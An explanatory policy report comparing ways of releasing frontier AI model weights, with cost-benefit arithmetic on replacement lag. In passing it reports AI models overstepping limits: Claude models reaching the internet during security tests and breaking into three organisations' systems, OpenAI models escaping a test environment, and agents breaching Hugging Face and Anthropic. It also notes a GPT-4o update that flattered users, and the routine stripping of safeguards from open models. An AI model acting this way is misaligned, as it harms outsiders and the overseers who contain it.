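# Does Withholding Frontier AI Model Weights Improve Outcomes? How to Compare Release Strategies

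## What it means to withhold model weights, and what the dispute is about

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, has billions of them, and they determine how the model responds to any input. Finding good values is expensive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the finished weights are stored as files, and anyone who has the files can copy them for almost nothing.

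The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, must decide who gets the model's weights. It can publish them, creating an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Or it can keep them on servers it controls and let people use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. In this report, "API access" means any use of a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor, limit or cut off that use. Meta's Llama and China's DeepSeek R1 are open-weight models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer their strongest models only through API access.

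### What a holder of the weights can do

An API user sends text and gets text back. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, but this happens on the developer's machines and under its rules. A person with the weights needs nobody's permission to run the model on their own computers without sending data to anyone, fine-tune it for a minority language or for medical note-taking, study its internal workings, remove its safeguards, or pass altered copies to others.

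Developers build some safeguards against misuse into the weights, by training the model to refuse certain requests or by filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Other safeguards surround the model, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring of use, and account bans. Publishing the weights removes these surrounding safeguards, because a downloaded copy runs without them. The safeguards in the weights remain in the copy, but a determined user can tamper with them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, lists more than 8,000 entries under the search term "abliterated", which describes models whose refusals someone has removed. The number shows that removal is routine, but it is a poor guide to harm because it doesn't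 measure what people did with the models.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". That is close to true of trained refusals, but filtering the training data works better. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples before training can be ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

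### The controls a developer gives up

The first thing a developer loses by releasing model weights is the ability to monitor how people use the model on their own hardware. Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on systems that Anthropic oversees. If the same people had run downloaded weights on their own hardware, Anthropic would have had no record to examine.

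A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to fix flaws in every copy. The host of a closed model can change the model or its filters once, and every user gets the fix. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a better version, but people who prefer the old one can keep using it.

A developer that withholds a model's weights can also switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The US government had ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Officials feared a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on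 the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique it had seen turned up only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It restored access a little over two weeks later.

Such an order could not have worked on weights that thousands of people had already downloaded. Withholding the weights made it possible to cut off access, which is an advantage if the danger is real. But if the danger is slight, as Anthropic maintained, the government used a single letter to take a working tool from what the company described as hundreds of millions of people. Users of open-weight models do not run that risk, and some choose open weights for this reason.

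### Why publication is irreversible

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it within hours because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded it. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, copies were soon all over the internet, and Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* reported re-uploads on GitHub and Hugging Face. Nothing suggests that this model was dangerous, but the episode shows that deleting a model within hours of publishing it can be too late to stop it from spreading.

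Takedowns have some effect. Bengio and colleagues note that when hosting sites remove a model, many casual users will not find another copy. But motivated users, the ones who concern a developer worried about serious misuse, will still find one.

A developer can publish withheld weights later, but it cannot take back weights it has published. Other things being equal, this favours waiting whenever the developer expects to learn something that could change its decision. But people who would have used the weights go without them in the meantime, and the option to publish later is worth much less once a rival has published an equally good model. The weights could also be stolen before the developer decides. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most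 sophisticated attackers.

### Weights, public access, and training data

People often use "closed" and "open" for several different decisions. A developer can withhold the weights while selling access to the model to anyone who will pay. It can refuse public access, or restrict access to chosen users. It can also publish the weights but withhold the training data and the code that produced them. The models below differ on all of these points. The details come from Bengio and colleagues and, for the two Claude models, from Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

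| Model | Can the public use it? | Can the public download the weights? | Are training data and code public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo (Google) | No | No | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Selected users only | No | No |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Yes | Yes, under a restrictive licence | No |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with limits on use |

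Mythos and Fable have the same underlying capabilities. Anthropic first showed Mythos to a select group and later released Fable, with more safeguards, for general use. It kept the weights private throughout, so whether the public should have had Fable sooner is a separate question from whether to release weights.

Open weights are harder to inspect than open-source software. A programmer can read source code line by line, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, which are much harder to examine without the data and code that produced them. Supporters of open weights often point to open-source software, which many strangers have read and improved, but because of this difference, that precedent supports open weights less directly.

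### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

The disagreement became a public quarrel in the summer of 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. One grievance was distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, which US officials accused Chinese laboratories of using to copy American work.

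Much of the industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they still oppose a prohibition. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength to detect and rehearse attacks. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories also defend distillation as an ordinary technique and want the law to deal separately with unlawful copying. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, called that defence the one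 surprising part of the letter.

Press accounts disagree about who signed, because the list grew. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories on the first day, with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic absent. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend. The final list, which Microsoft put at more than 270 companies and organisations on 3 August, also includes Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

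OpenAI and Google signed the letter while keeping their own best models closed. This is consistent, because the letter opposes a government ban, and a company can believe that the law should allow publication but that publishing its own strongest model would be a mistake.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither of his two fears. The first is that an authoritarian government will have stronger AI than the United States, and such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and never publish it. The second is that AI will be misused in cyber or biological attacks, or will pursue aims its makers did not intend. Legitimate American businesses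 are unlikely to carry out such attacks. Amodei instead asked for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He said the testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

He agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He disagreed with them about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years to develop and deliver even in the best case.

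Neither side offered measurements, and each chose an example from a field that suits its argument. The signatories wrote about cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it in days, while Amodei wrote about disease, where defenders still have a long job ahead once they know the threat. Both could be right about their own field. At least one real case also supports the signatories. CBS News reported that after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's attempts at reverse engineering, and it turned to open-weight models to help investigate. Closed access hindered the investigation, though a closed developer could have reduced the problem by relaxing the filters for investigators it had checked.

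The two sides also differ over timing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when a maker can recall its product, but nobody can withdraw published weights after they prove dangerous. Amodei's proposal also has a problem, because he did not say what should happen to a model that fails. The developer of a closed model could add filters and monitoring and try again, but the developer of an open-weight model has fewer remedies, so applying the same test to everyone might in practice stop mainly open releases.

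### Who profits from which answer

Nvidia sells the chips on which models run, and every organisation that runs its own copy of a model is a possible customer. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X (Fortune, 2026). In September Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, where more than 18 million people share over 3 million models. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

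Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers on which many customers run downloaded models. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, also sells cloud computing, and its chief executive argued that developers who ran its open Qwen models locally would need the cloud for their finished products. Those models had passed a billion downloads by January 2026. But *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes how, since September 2025, Alibaba has kept its most capable models behind its API and published smaller ones.

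Anthropic, by contrast, has a commercial interest in restricting open weights, because it sells API access and cheap open-weight models from China are winning customers from it and from OpenAI. Axios reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was his aim. OpenAI also sells API access but signed the letter, so a company's source of revenue does not reliably predict its position.

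These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show whether the claims are true. Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve some credence. The signatories had an incentive to play down the loss of control over published weights, yet they openly acknowledged it.

The US government has not settled whether developers should release or withhold model weights, so for now the decision rests mostly with the developers. In November 2026 the government was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but it had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

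### A question that has an answer

Whether withholding weights "improves outcomes" depends on the alternative. A developer might compare API access with publication today, or with publication in six months. It should not compare a world where nobody has the weights with one where everybody does, because it controls only its own model. If a rival will publish an equivalent in four months, withholding mainly changes what happens during those four months. The effects may last longer, for instance if defenders use the time to fix software that attackers would otherwise have broken into.

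The answer also depends on whose outcomes count and over what period. The developer's revenue, a hospital's wish to keep patient records on its own machines, and the safety of people who might be attacked can favor different release decisions. A delay that prevents some attacks this winter might also leave a few companies with more power over the technology years later.

The question for a particular model is whether, over a stated number of months or years, the public would be better off if the developer offered only API access than if it published the weights today. The comparison has to account for what other developers are likely to publish in the meantime.

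## Listing the release options that could really be carried out

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that private firms would invest too little in invention, and concluded that the government or another non-profit body should finance it. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), Harold Demsetz objected that Arrow had argued that private finance falls short of an ideal, but had not shown that a real government agency would come closer. Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) likens Arrow's reasoning to that of a skating judge who watches the first of two contestants and then gives the prize to the second without seeing them skate.

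Demsetz used the term "nirvana approach" for comparing an existing, imperfect arrangement with an ideal one when the real choice is between imperfect arrangements. In the passage that Conversable Economist (2021) quotes, he still allows economists to use an ideal as a standard, provided that they measure every practical alternative against the same one.

He thought the nirvana approach tends to lead to three mistakes. The first is to assume that an untried alternative works well, which he called the "grass is always greener" fallacy. The second, the "free lunch" fallacy, is to fault an arrangement for leaving something undone without asking what doing it would cost. He pointed out that a mine isn't inefficient just because it leaves ore that is too expensive to dig up. The third is to expect people to behave better than they do. Both supporters and opponents of withholding weights can make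 all three mistakes.

### Ideal closure and ideal openness

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose restricting the most capable models to controlled channels with identity checks and logs, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party. They contrast this with published weights, which they correctly say the developer cannot monitor or recall. But closed access in practice is less controlled than the version they propose. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) reports that a single reselling network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent Claude accounts at once. The names on those accounts would not have led to the real users. Toh and Jain do not claim that their scheme would end misuse, but a developer will still overrate withholding if it compares open weights with full traceability instead of with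 closed access as it exists.

The opposite error is to compare closed access as it really exists with open release on the assumption that others will deal with its dangers in time. The AI Frontiers guest essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects that closed frontier models leave everyone renting from a few firms whose products they cannot inspect or adapt. That is a real drawback. But the essay also compares AI with fire, which people shared widely while they wrote fire codes and built fire engines. Its argument depends on banks, software vendors and sellers of synthetic DNA to block misuse downstream. Some of them will, but a developer cannot make them, and attackers can download the weights on the same day as defenders.

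### How researchers have classified the options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaces the choice between open and closed with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. People use a hosted model through a website or app, while a fully open model comes with its training data and code. Irene Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, argues that more open systems are easier for outsiders to study, but their risks are harder for the developer to control.

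Her list mixes the choice of who gets access with the choice of what they get. A developer has to make these choices separately, because it can open a website, an API or a download either to everyone or only to people it approves. The list also includes staged release, which is a way of moving between levels over time.

What users receive matters a great deal. *Structured Access* (Toby Shevlane, 2022) explains that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Structured access means letting people use the model without giving them a copy. It requires rules about who may use the model and for what, and barriers that stop users from altering or rebuilding it, because users who can do that can escape the rules.

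Shevlane argues that releasing only part of the information about a model cannot allow the good uses while preventing the bad ones. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they tried publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could not generate text unless they found substitute code online, in which case they had full use of the model.

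*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews three technical compromises between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. A developer could split the model so that part runs on the user's machine and part on the developer's server, tie the model to secure hardware, or publish it in encrypted form. Splitting slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden part. Hardware locking needs specialised equipment that many users lack. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while leading language models have many billions. All three methods may improve, but a developer choosing today cannot count on them for a frontier model.

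Toh and Jain propose sorting models into three tiers. Small models for learning would have open weights. More capable models for research would require users to register and would sometimes have gated downloads. The public could never download frontier models, and only vetted organisations could use them. A model's tier would depend on its capability, its autonomy, the field it is used in, and its purpose and safety record. If these factors pointed to different tiers, the highest would apply. Toh and Jain want independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, to define the tiers. A single developer can apply such tiers to its own models but cannot impose them on others, so for one company the scheme means choosing how to release each model.

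A developer has six workable options: publish the weights at launch, publish them after a delay, publish the weights of an older or smaller model, sell API access, limit access to vetted users, or keep the model for internal use.

### Options that publish weights

If a developer publishes weights at launch, anyone can download them, but large models need more computing power than most people own, so many will use a copy hosted by a company. The developer's only remaining safeguards are those it trained into the model and the terms of its licence. Licences are weak protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence forbade. The developer also loses sales, because other hosts can offer the same model without paying to train it.

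The worst failure is for the developer to discover a danger too late. Toh and Jain point out that safety tests examine the developer's original model, while people may use versions that others have altered. Developers can partly address this by altering the model themselves before release and testing the result. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of the ten most downloaded open model families of 2025, limited to one per organisation, and found reports of such tests only for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

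A developer that publishes the weights after a delay first offers the model through its own servers and studies how people use it. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. More recently, the Chinese company Z.AI staged the release of its model GLM-5.3. The developer keeps control early on and still provides access later, but it has to pay for the research that justifies the wait. It may also have to tolerate some misuse. Casper and colleagues note that such a developer would typically not restrict customers' fine-tuning data, because it wants to see what people would do with the weights.

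A delay can end early if the weights leak. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and intended to publish the weights later, but Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days. A delay can also last longer than promised, because a developer earning money from API access has a reason to keep postponing. It is hard to say how common staging is among open models. Casper and colleagues found no mention of it for any of the ten families they studied, though some developers may have done it without saying so.

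The third option is to publish an older or smaller model and keep the best one closed. Users can run and alter the published model freely, and the developer still sells its best one. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, two days before its stronger closed model GPT-5. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was behind the frontier. Alibaba has followed a similar policy since September 2025.

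Releasing only older models' weights is easier to sustain than publishing everything, but it does less for people who need top performance together with privacy or control. We also can't judge a model's safety by its distance from the frontier. If the best models improve quickly, a model that lags them by a year may still be able to do things that worried its developer a year earlier. Developers who use this option should test the older model against a fixed standard of danger.

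### Options that keep the weights on the developer's servers

With API access, anyone who can pay and lives in a permitted country can use the model, and the developer keeps its filters, monitoring and power to ban accounts. The developer can also undo a mistake, as OpenAI did when it restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

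The developer pays for servers and for staff to investigate abuse, but it charges users for access. Researchers can send queries and sometimes fine-tune the model, but they cannot examine it as closely as they could with the weights. Users depend on the provider's prices, filters and continued service.

Vetted access limits use to people the developer has checked. Özcan and colleagues suggest a sandbox, in which approved researchers experiment with a model without handling its weights. They also suggest verified downloads for credentialed researchers, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. A developer can shut a sandbox, but if it gives the weights to a hundred laboratories, it relies on everyone in them never to pass on a copy. Relying on that is Demsetz's third mistake. For a model whose weights would be dangerous in public, the only form of vetted access that belongs on the list is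 therefore one that keeps the weights on controlled servers.

Even then, vetting can fail. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that members of an online forum had gained access to the model. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at another company. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity extended beyond the contractor. Each organisation a developer approves adds people whose credentials someone could misuse, so vetting provides less security as the list of approved users grows.

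A developer that keeps a model for internal use gives the public nothing directly. It needs no customer support or public filters, but it has to recover the cost of training in other ways, such as using the model to build products or speed up its own research. Outsiders cannot check its claims about what the model can do, and Solaiman notes that companies can pick flattering examples when they demonstrate such models.

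Internal use still carries risks to the public. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during security tests and broke into the real systems of three organisations. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment. No customer was involved in these tests, so a developer that never releases a model could cause the same kind of harm.

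### Four questions about feasibility

The comparison should include only options the developer could carry out, which depends partly on what it can afford. Posting files online is cheap, but someone still has to pay for the training. AI Frontiers, which favours openness, concedes that perhaps only firms with other lucrative businesses will publish frontier weights without a direct return, and perhaps only for a time. Closed options have running costs too. Özcan and colleagues warn that access programmes for vetted users need continuing funding for monitoring and infrastructure.

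Whether a developer can carry out a release option depends partly on how long it can keep the weights secret. A developer that publishes them at launch doesn't have to keep them secret after that. One that plans a six-month delay has to protect them for six months, and one that relies on API access has to protect them for as long as secrecy matters.

The option must also be lawful, which depends on the country and the date. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025 the United States had no enforceable framework aimed at open-weight models, while the European Union's voluntary code included pre-release safety measures for both open and closed developers. AI Frontiers argues that closed developers can comply more easily with export controls and liability rules because they keep custody of their models. But custody also makes them easier to regulate, as Anthropic found with the order of June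 2026. A developer with better identity checks could have obeyed that order without shutting out every customer.

Finally, competition may push a developer to change course, so it should not evaluate an option as if it would stay open or closed for years when it is likely to switch within months. Meta long championed open frontier models, but by August 2025 it had delayed its largest one and suggested that it might keep future models closed. Closed developers face pressure to open theirs, because once a rival publishes an equivalent model, customers may leave and keeping the weights secret protects much less.

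Which release options are feasible depends on the developer. A university consortium can publish weights but probably cannot run a service for millions of people. A start-up may be able to run the service but not to protect the weights from a determined thief. Developers also have an incentive to call an option impossible when it is merely unprofitable. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers record which risk controls they considered and why they chose as they did. If a developer publishes that record, outsiders can judge whether it could have carried out the options it called impossible.

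### Fraudulent accounts and resold access

Closed access can fail in several ways, which give outsiders very different things. Someone with a resold account can use the model, but its safeguards still run. A rival that distils the model gets a partial imitation that the original developer cannot control. Someone who steals the weights gets the model itself. So the existence of fraudulent accounts does not show that closed access is no better than publishing the weights.

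A reseller opens many accounts under false details, forwards each customer's request through one of them, and passes back the answer. When the developer bans an account, the reseller switches to another. Some networks also mix different customers' traffic, which makes suspicious patterns harder to see. The developer's filters still apply to each request, but its bans are much less effective because it doesn't know who is asking.

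Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a February 2026 letter in which OpenAI described the same trade to a US congressional committee. The letter mentions networks of unauthorised resellers and "third-party routers" that hide where requests come from. So two competing companies have reported the problem, though both would benefit if the government acted against it.

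Monitoring catches some abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance and scams. The report provides little evidence on whether closed models are misused more than open ones, because nobody keeps comparable records for downloaded copies.

### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of using the answers to improve their own models. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July, and more than 23 million to Moonshot, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*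 (2026). In an earlier letter described by Lawfare, Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges by operators affiliated with Alibaba from 22 April to 5 June. The two periods overlap, so the Alibaba figures can't be added together.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made similar accusations in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six firms and asserted that distillation was central to the firms' development. They said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the open-weight model behind the summer's dispute. If they are right, API access to a closed model helped produce a strong open-weight one.

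The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 months after R1 first appeared. That part of the list is wrong unless the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as common practice and said American firms had distilled many Chinese models. Much of this disputes whether the conduct was wrong and leaves open whether it happened on the scale alleged. Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, whose report The Straits Times published as *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Computer Weekly adds that the American companies also face accusations of training on other people's work without permission. Those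 accusations are relevant to fairness, but they don't help a developer predict whether API access will leak capabilities.

Even if Anthropic counted correctly, the number of exchanges does not measure how much ability passed from one model to another. Ten thousand well-chosen answers might improve a model more than a million ordinary ones. The rising totals could reflect better detection as well as more distillation.

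Two other findings suggest that a developer can limit distillation. Anthropic reported in October that, in early results, new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, while its filters wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to EconoTimes. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the campaigns Anthropic identified all targeted its generally available models, not the restricted Mythos. Vetted access may therefore protect against distillation much better than public API access, though distillers may simply have chosen the models that were easiest to access.

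### Intrusions and the security of weights

In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, after its human researchers had failed for days. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* explains that the agents exploited flaws in outside suppliers' software. They reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic said that the agents did not access its source code or model weights, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

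Both companies had reasons to shape the story, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and Cathedral sells cybersecurity. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the findings for the Washington Post, thought Cathedral had found something big and Anthropic could have done much better.

Infobae also describes an intrusion at OpenAI in July, when three researchers reached an internal code repository in under 72 hours and spent less than $3,000 on AI. It suggests that the laboratories protect their models much more heavily than their offices, which are about as secure as any other company's. That is plausible, and it would explain why neither intrusion reached a model. But intrusions that stop at office systems don't test how well the models are protected, and a government that wanted the weights would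 probably be more patient than a company seeking a reward for finding flaws.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND catalogued 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. They also defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each could probably stop. The first should stop amateurs, the third criminal gangs and many insiders, and the fifth the most determined efforts of the most capable states. They concluded that reaching the fifth level would take years of further investment. Concern about insiders is not only theoretical, since an OpenAI engineer was arrested in October 2026 on suspicion of hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room.

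The effect of weight theft depends on who steals the weights. If someone leaks them online, the result is the same as publication, only earlier and without preparation. If a state steals them, it will probably keep them to itself, so the public still lacks access while one powerful government has an unmonitored copy. A developer comparing API access with publication should include some chance of each, and both chances grow the longer it plans to keep the weights secret.

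For a company that sells AI services and has a model near the frontier, the four questions have roughly these answers.

| Option | Can the company afford it? | Must the weights stay secret? | Is it lawful? | Will it last under competition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at launch | Only with other income or outside funding | No | Depends on the country; custody rules are hard to meet | Published copies last, but the company may close its next model |
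| Weights after a delay | Yes, if sales during the delay cover the research | Until the release date | Depends on the law at the release date | Uncertain: a leak, a rival or a change of mind can upset the plan |
| Weights of an older or smaller model | Usually, since the best model still earns money | Yes, for the best model | As for launch, but a weaker model may fall below legal thresholds | Fairly well; OpenAI and Alibaba have both done it |
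| API access | Yes, while customers cover servers and monitoring | Yes, for as long as the secret matters | Usually, though a government can order a suspension | Until open equivalents take too many customers |
| Vetted access on controlled servers | Harder, with fewer customers and more checking | Yes, and partners must protect their credentials | Easier, because the company knows its users | While users cannot get an equal model elsewhere |
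| Internal use only | Only if internal gains or investors cover the cost | Yes | Usually, though testing can still harm outsiders | Poorly, if rivals earn money from similar models |

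## Estimating how soon someone else would release an equivalent model

Withholding a model's weights keeps a capability from the public only until another developer publishes the weights of a model that can do the same things. The replacement lag, L, is the time until that release, given that the first developer withholds its own weights.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could write sophisticated exploits (programs that attack a flaw in software) without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, explains that the company expected other models to gain this ability, so it gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders to let them prepare. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, and Fasano and colleagues concluded that the models Anthropic expected had arrived.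 If GLM-5.3 is equivalent to Mythos Preview, which other testers' results leave in some doubt, the replacement lag was a little under five months.

### What withholding changes

Let h be the harm per month that public weights add to API access, and b the benefit per month that they add, both in the same units. Suppose the developer counts effects over T months, and someone else publishes an equivalent model after L of them. If the developer publishes today, the public has the weights for all T months, and the net harm is (h − b) × T. If the developer withholds, the public has equivalent weights for only T − L months. The gain from withholding is the difference:

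(h − b) × T − (h − b) × (T − L) = (h − b) × L

T drops out because the public eventually gets an equivalent model whether the weights are published or withheld, so the outcomes differ only during the first L months. Publication mostly brings forward harm and benefit that would have occurred anyway.

Some effects outlast the lag. A flaw that defenders repair during those months stays repaired, and a research project that died for want of the weights may never restart. Calling the sum of these lasting effects E, with gains from withholding counted as positive, gives:

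Gain from withholding ≈ (h − b) × L + E

If h is 10 and b is 6, withholding gains 4 units a month, or 16 over a four-month lag and 96 over a two-year lag. If h is 6 and b is 10, withholding loses the same amounts. The lag affects the size of the first term but not its sign.

A short lag makes the whole decision matter less, including the benefits of publishing early, though people often treat it as an argument for publishing. A commentator at Lawfare argued that governments should prepare for a world where everyone can run a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". Preparing is sensible, but even four months without a very dangerous model could still be very valuable. A short lag makes withholding the worse choice only if withholding has costs that don't shrink with the lag. For example, if guarding the weights and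 vetting users costs 20 units regardless of the lag, and withholding gains 4 units a month, withholding is worthwhile only if the lag exceeds five months.

The formula also assumes that every month of public access does the same harm. Harm might instead come in a burst, if attackers use a new model to exploit flaws that defenders then repair within a few months. Withholding the weights would only delay that burst, unless defenders used the time to make it smaller. Likewise, a one-time benefit, such as a discovery that researchers could make only with the weights, would arrive L months later rather than be lost.

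Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, reasoned similarly about Mythos. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) repeats his earlier view that publishing Mythos's weights in April would have looked more like an acceleration than a step change in risk. His evidence was that little had visibly gone wrong in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. But by then defenders had already had Mythos for more than four months, so a quiet September is weak evidence of what would have happened after an April release. In October, after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures, he wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it.

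### Uncertain lags

A developer has to decide before it knows L. If h and b are constant, it should use the average of the possible lags, weighted by their probabilities, which can be much longer than the most likely lag. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a rival publishes in four months and a 30% chance that nobody does for two years. The average lag is then 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 24 = 10 months.

A developer that looks only one year ahead should count the two-year lag as 12 months, which lowers the average to 6.4 months. Adding up each month's probability that no equivalent has appeared yet gives the same figure. That probability is 100% in each of the first four months and 30% in each of the next eight, so the sum is 4 + 2.4 = 6.4. The monthly method is easier to update, since a rival's announcement changes only some months' probabilities.

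Multiplying the average monthly harm by the average lag underestimates the expected harm of a release if the most dangerous models also take longest to replace. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, the model does 1 unit of net harm a month and a rival replaces it after 4 months, for a total of 4 units. In the other, it does 9 units a month and rivals are so wary of publishing anything like it that the lag is 16 months, for a total of 144. The expected harm is the average of the two totals, 74 units, whereas multiplying the averages gives 5 × 10 = 50.

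### Partial substitutes

Open-weight models improve gradually, so before a full equivalent appears there is usually a weaker model that does part of the work. What matters is which part. If a substitute already supplies a share p of the harm and a share q of the benefit, withholding gains this much each month:

(1 − p) × h − (1 − q) × b

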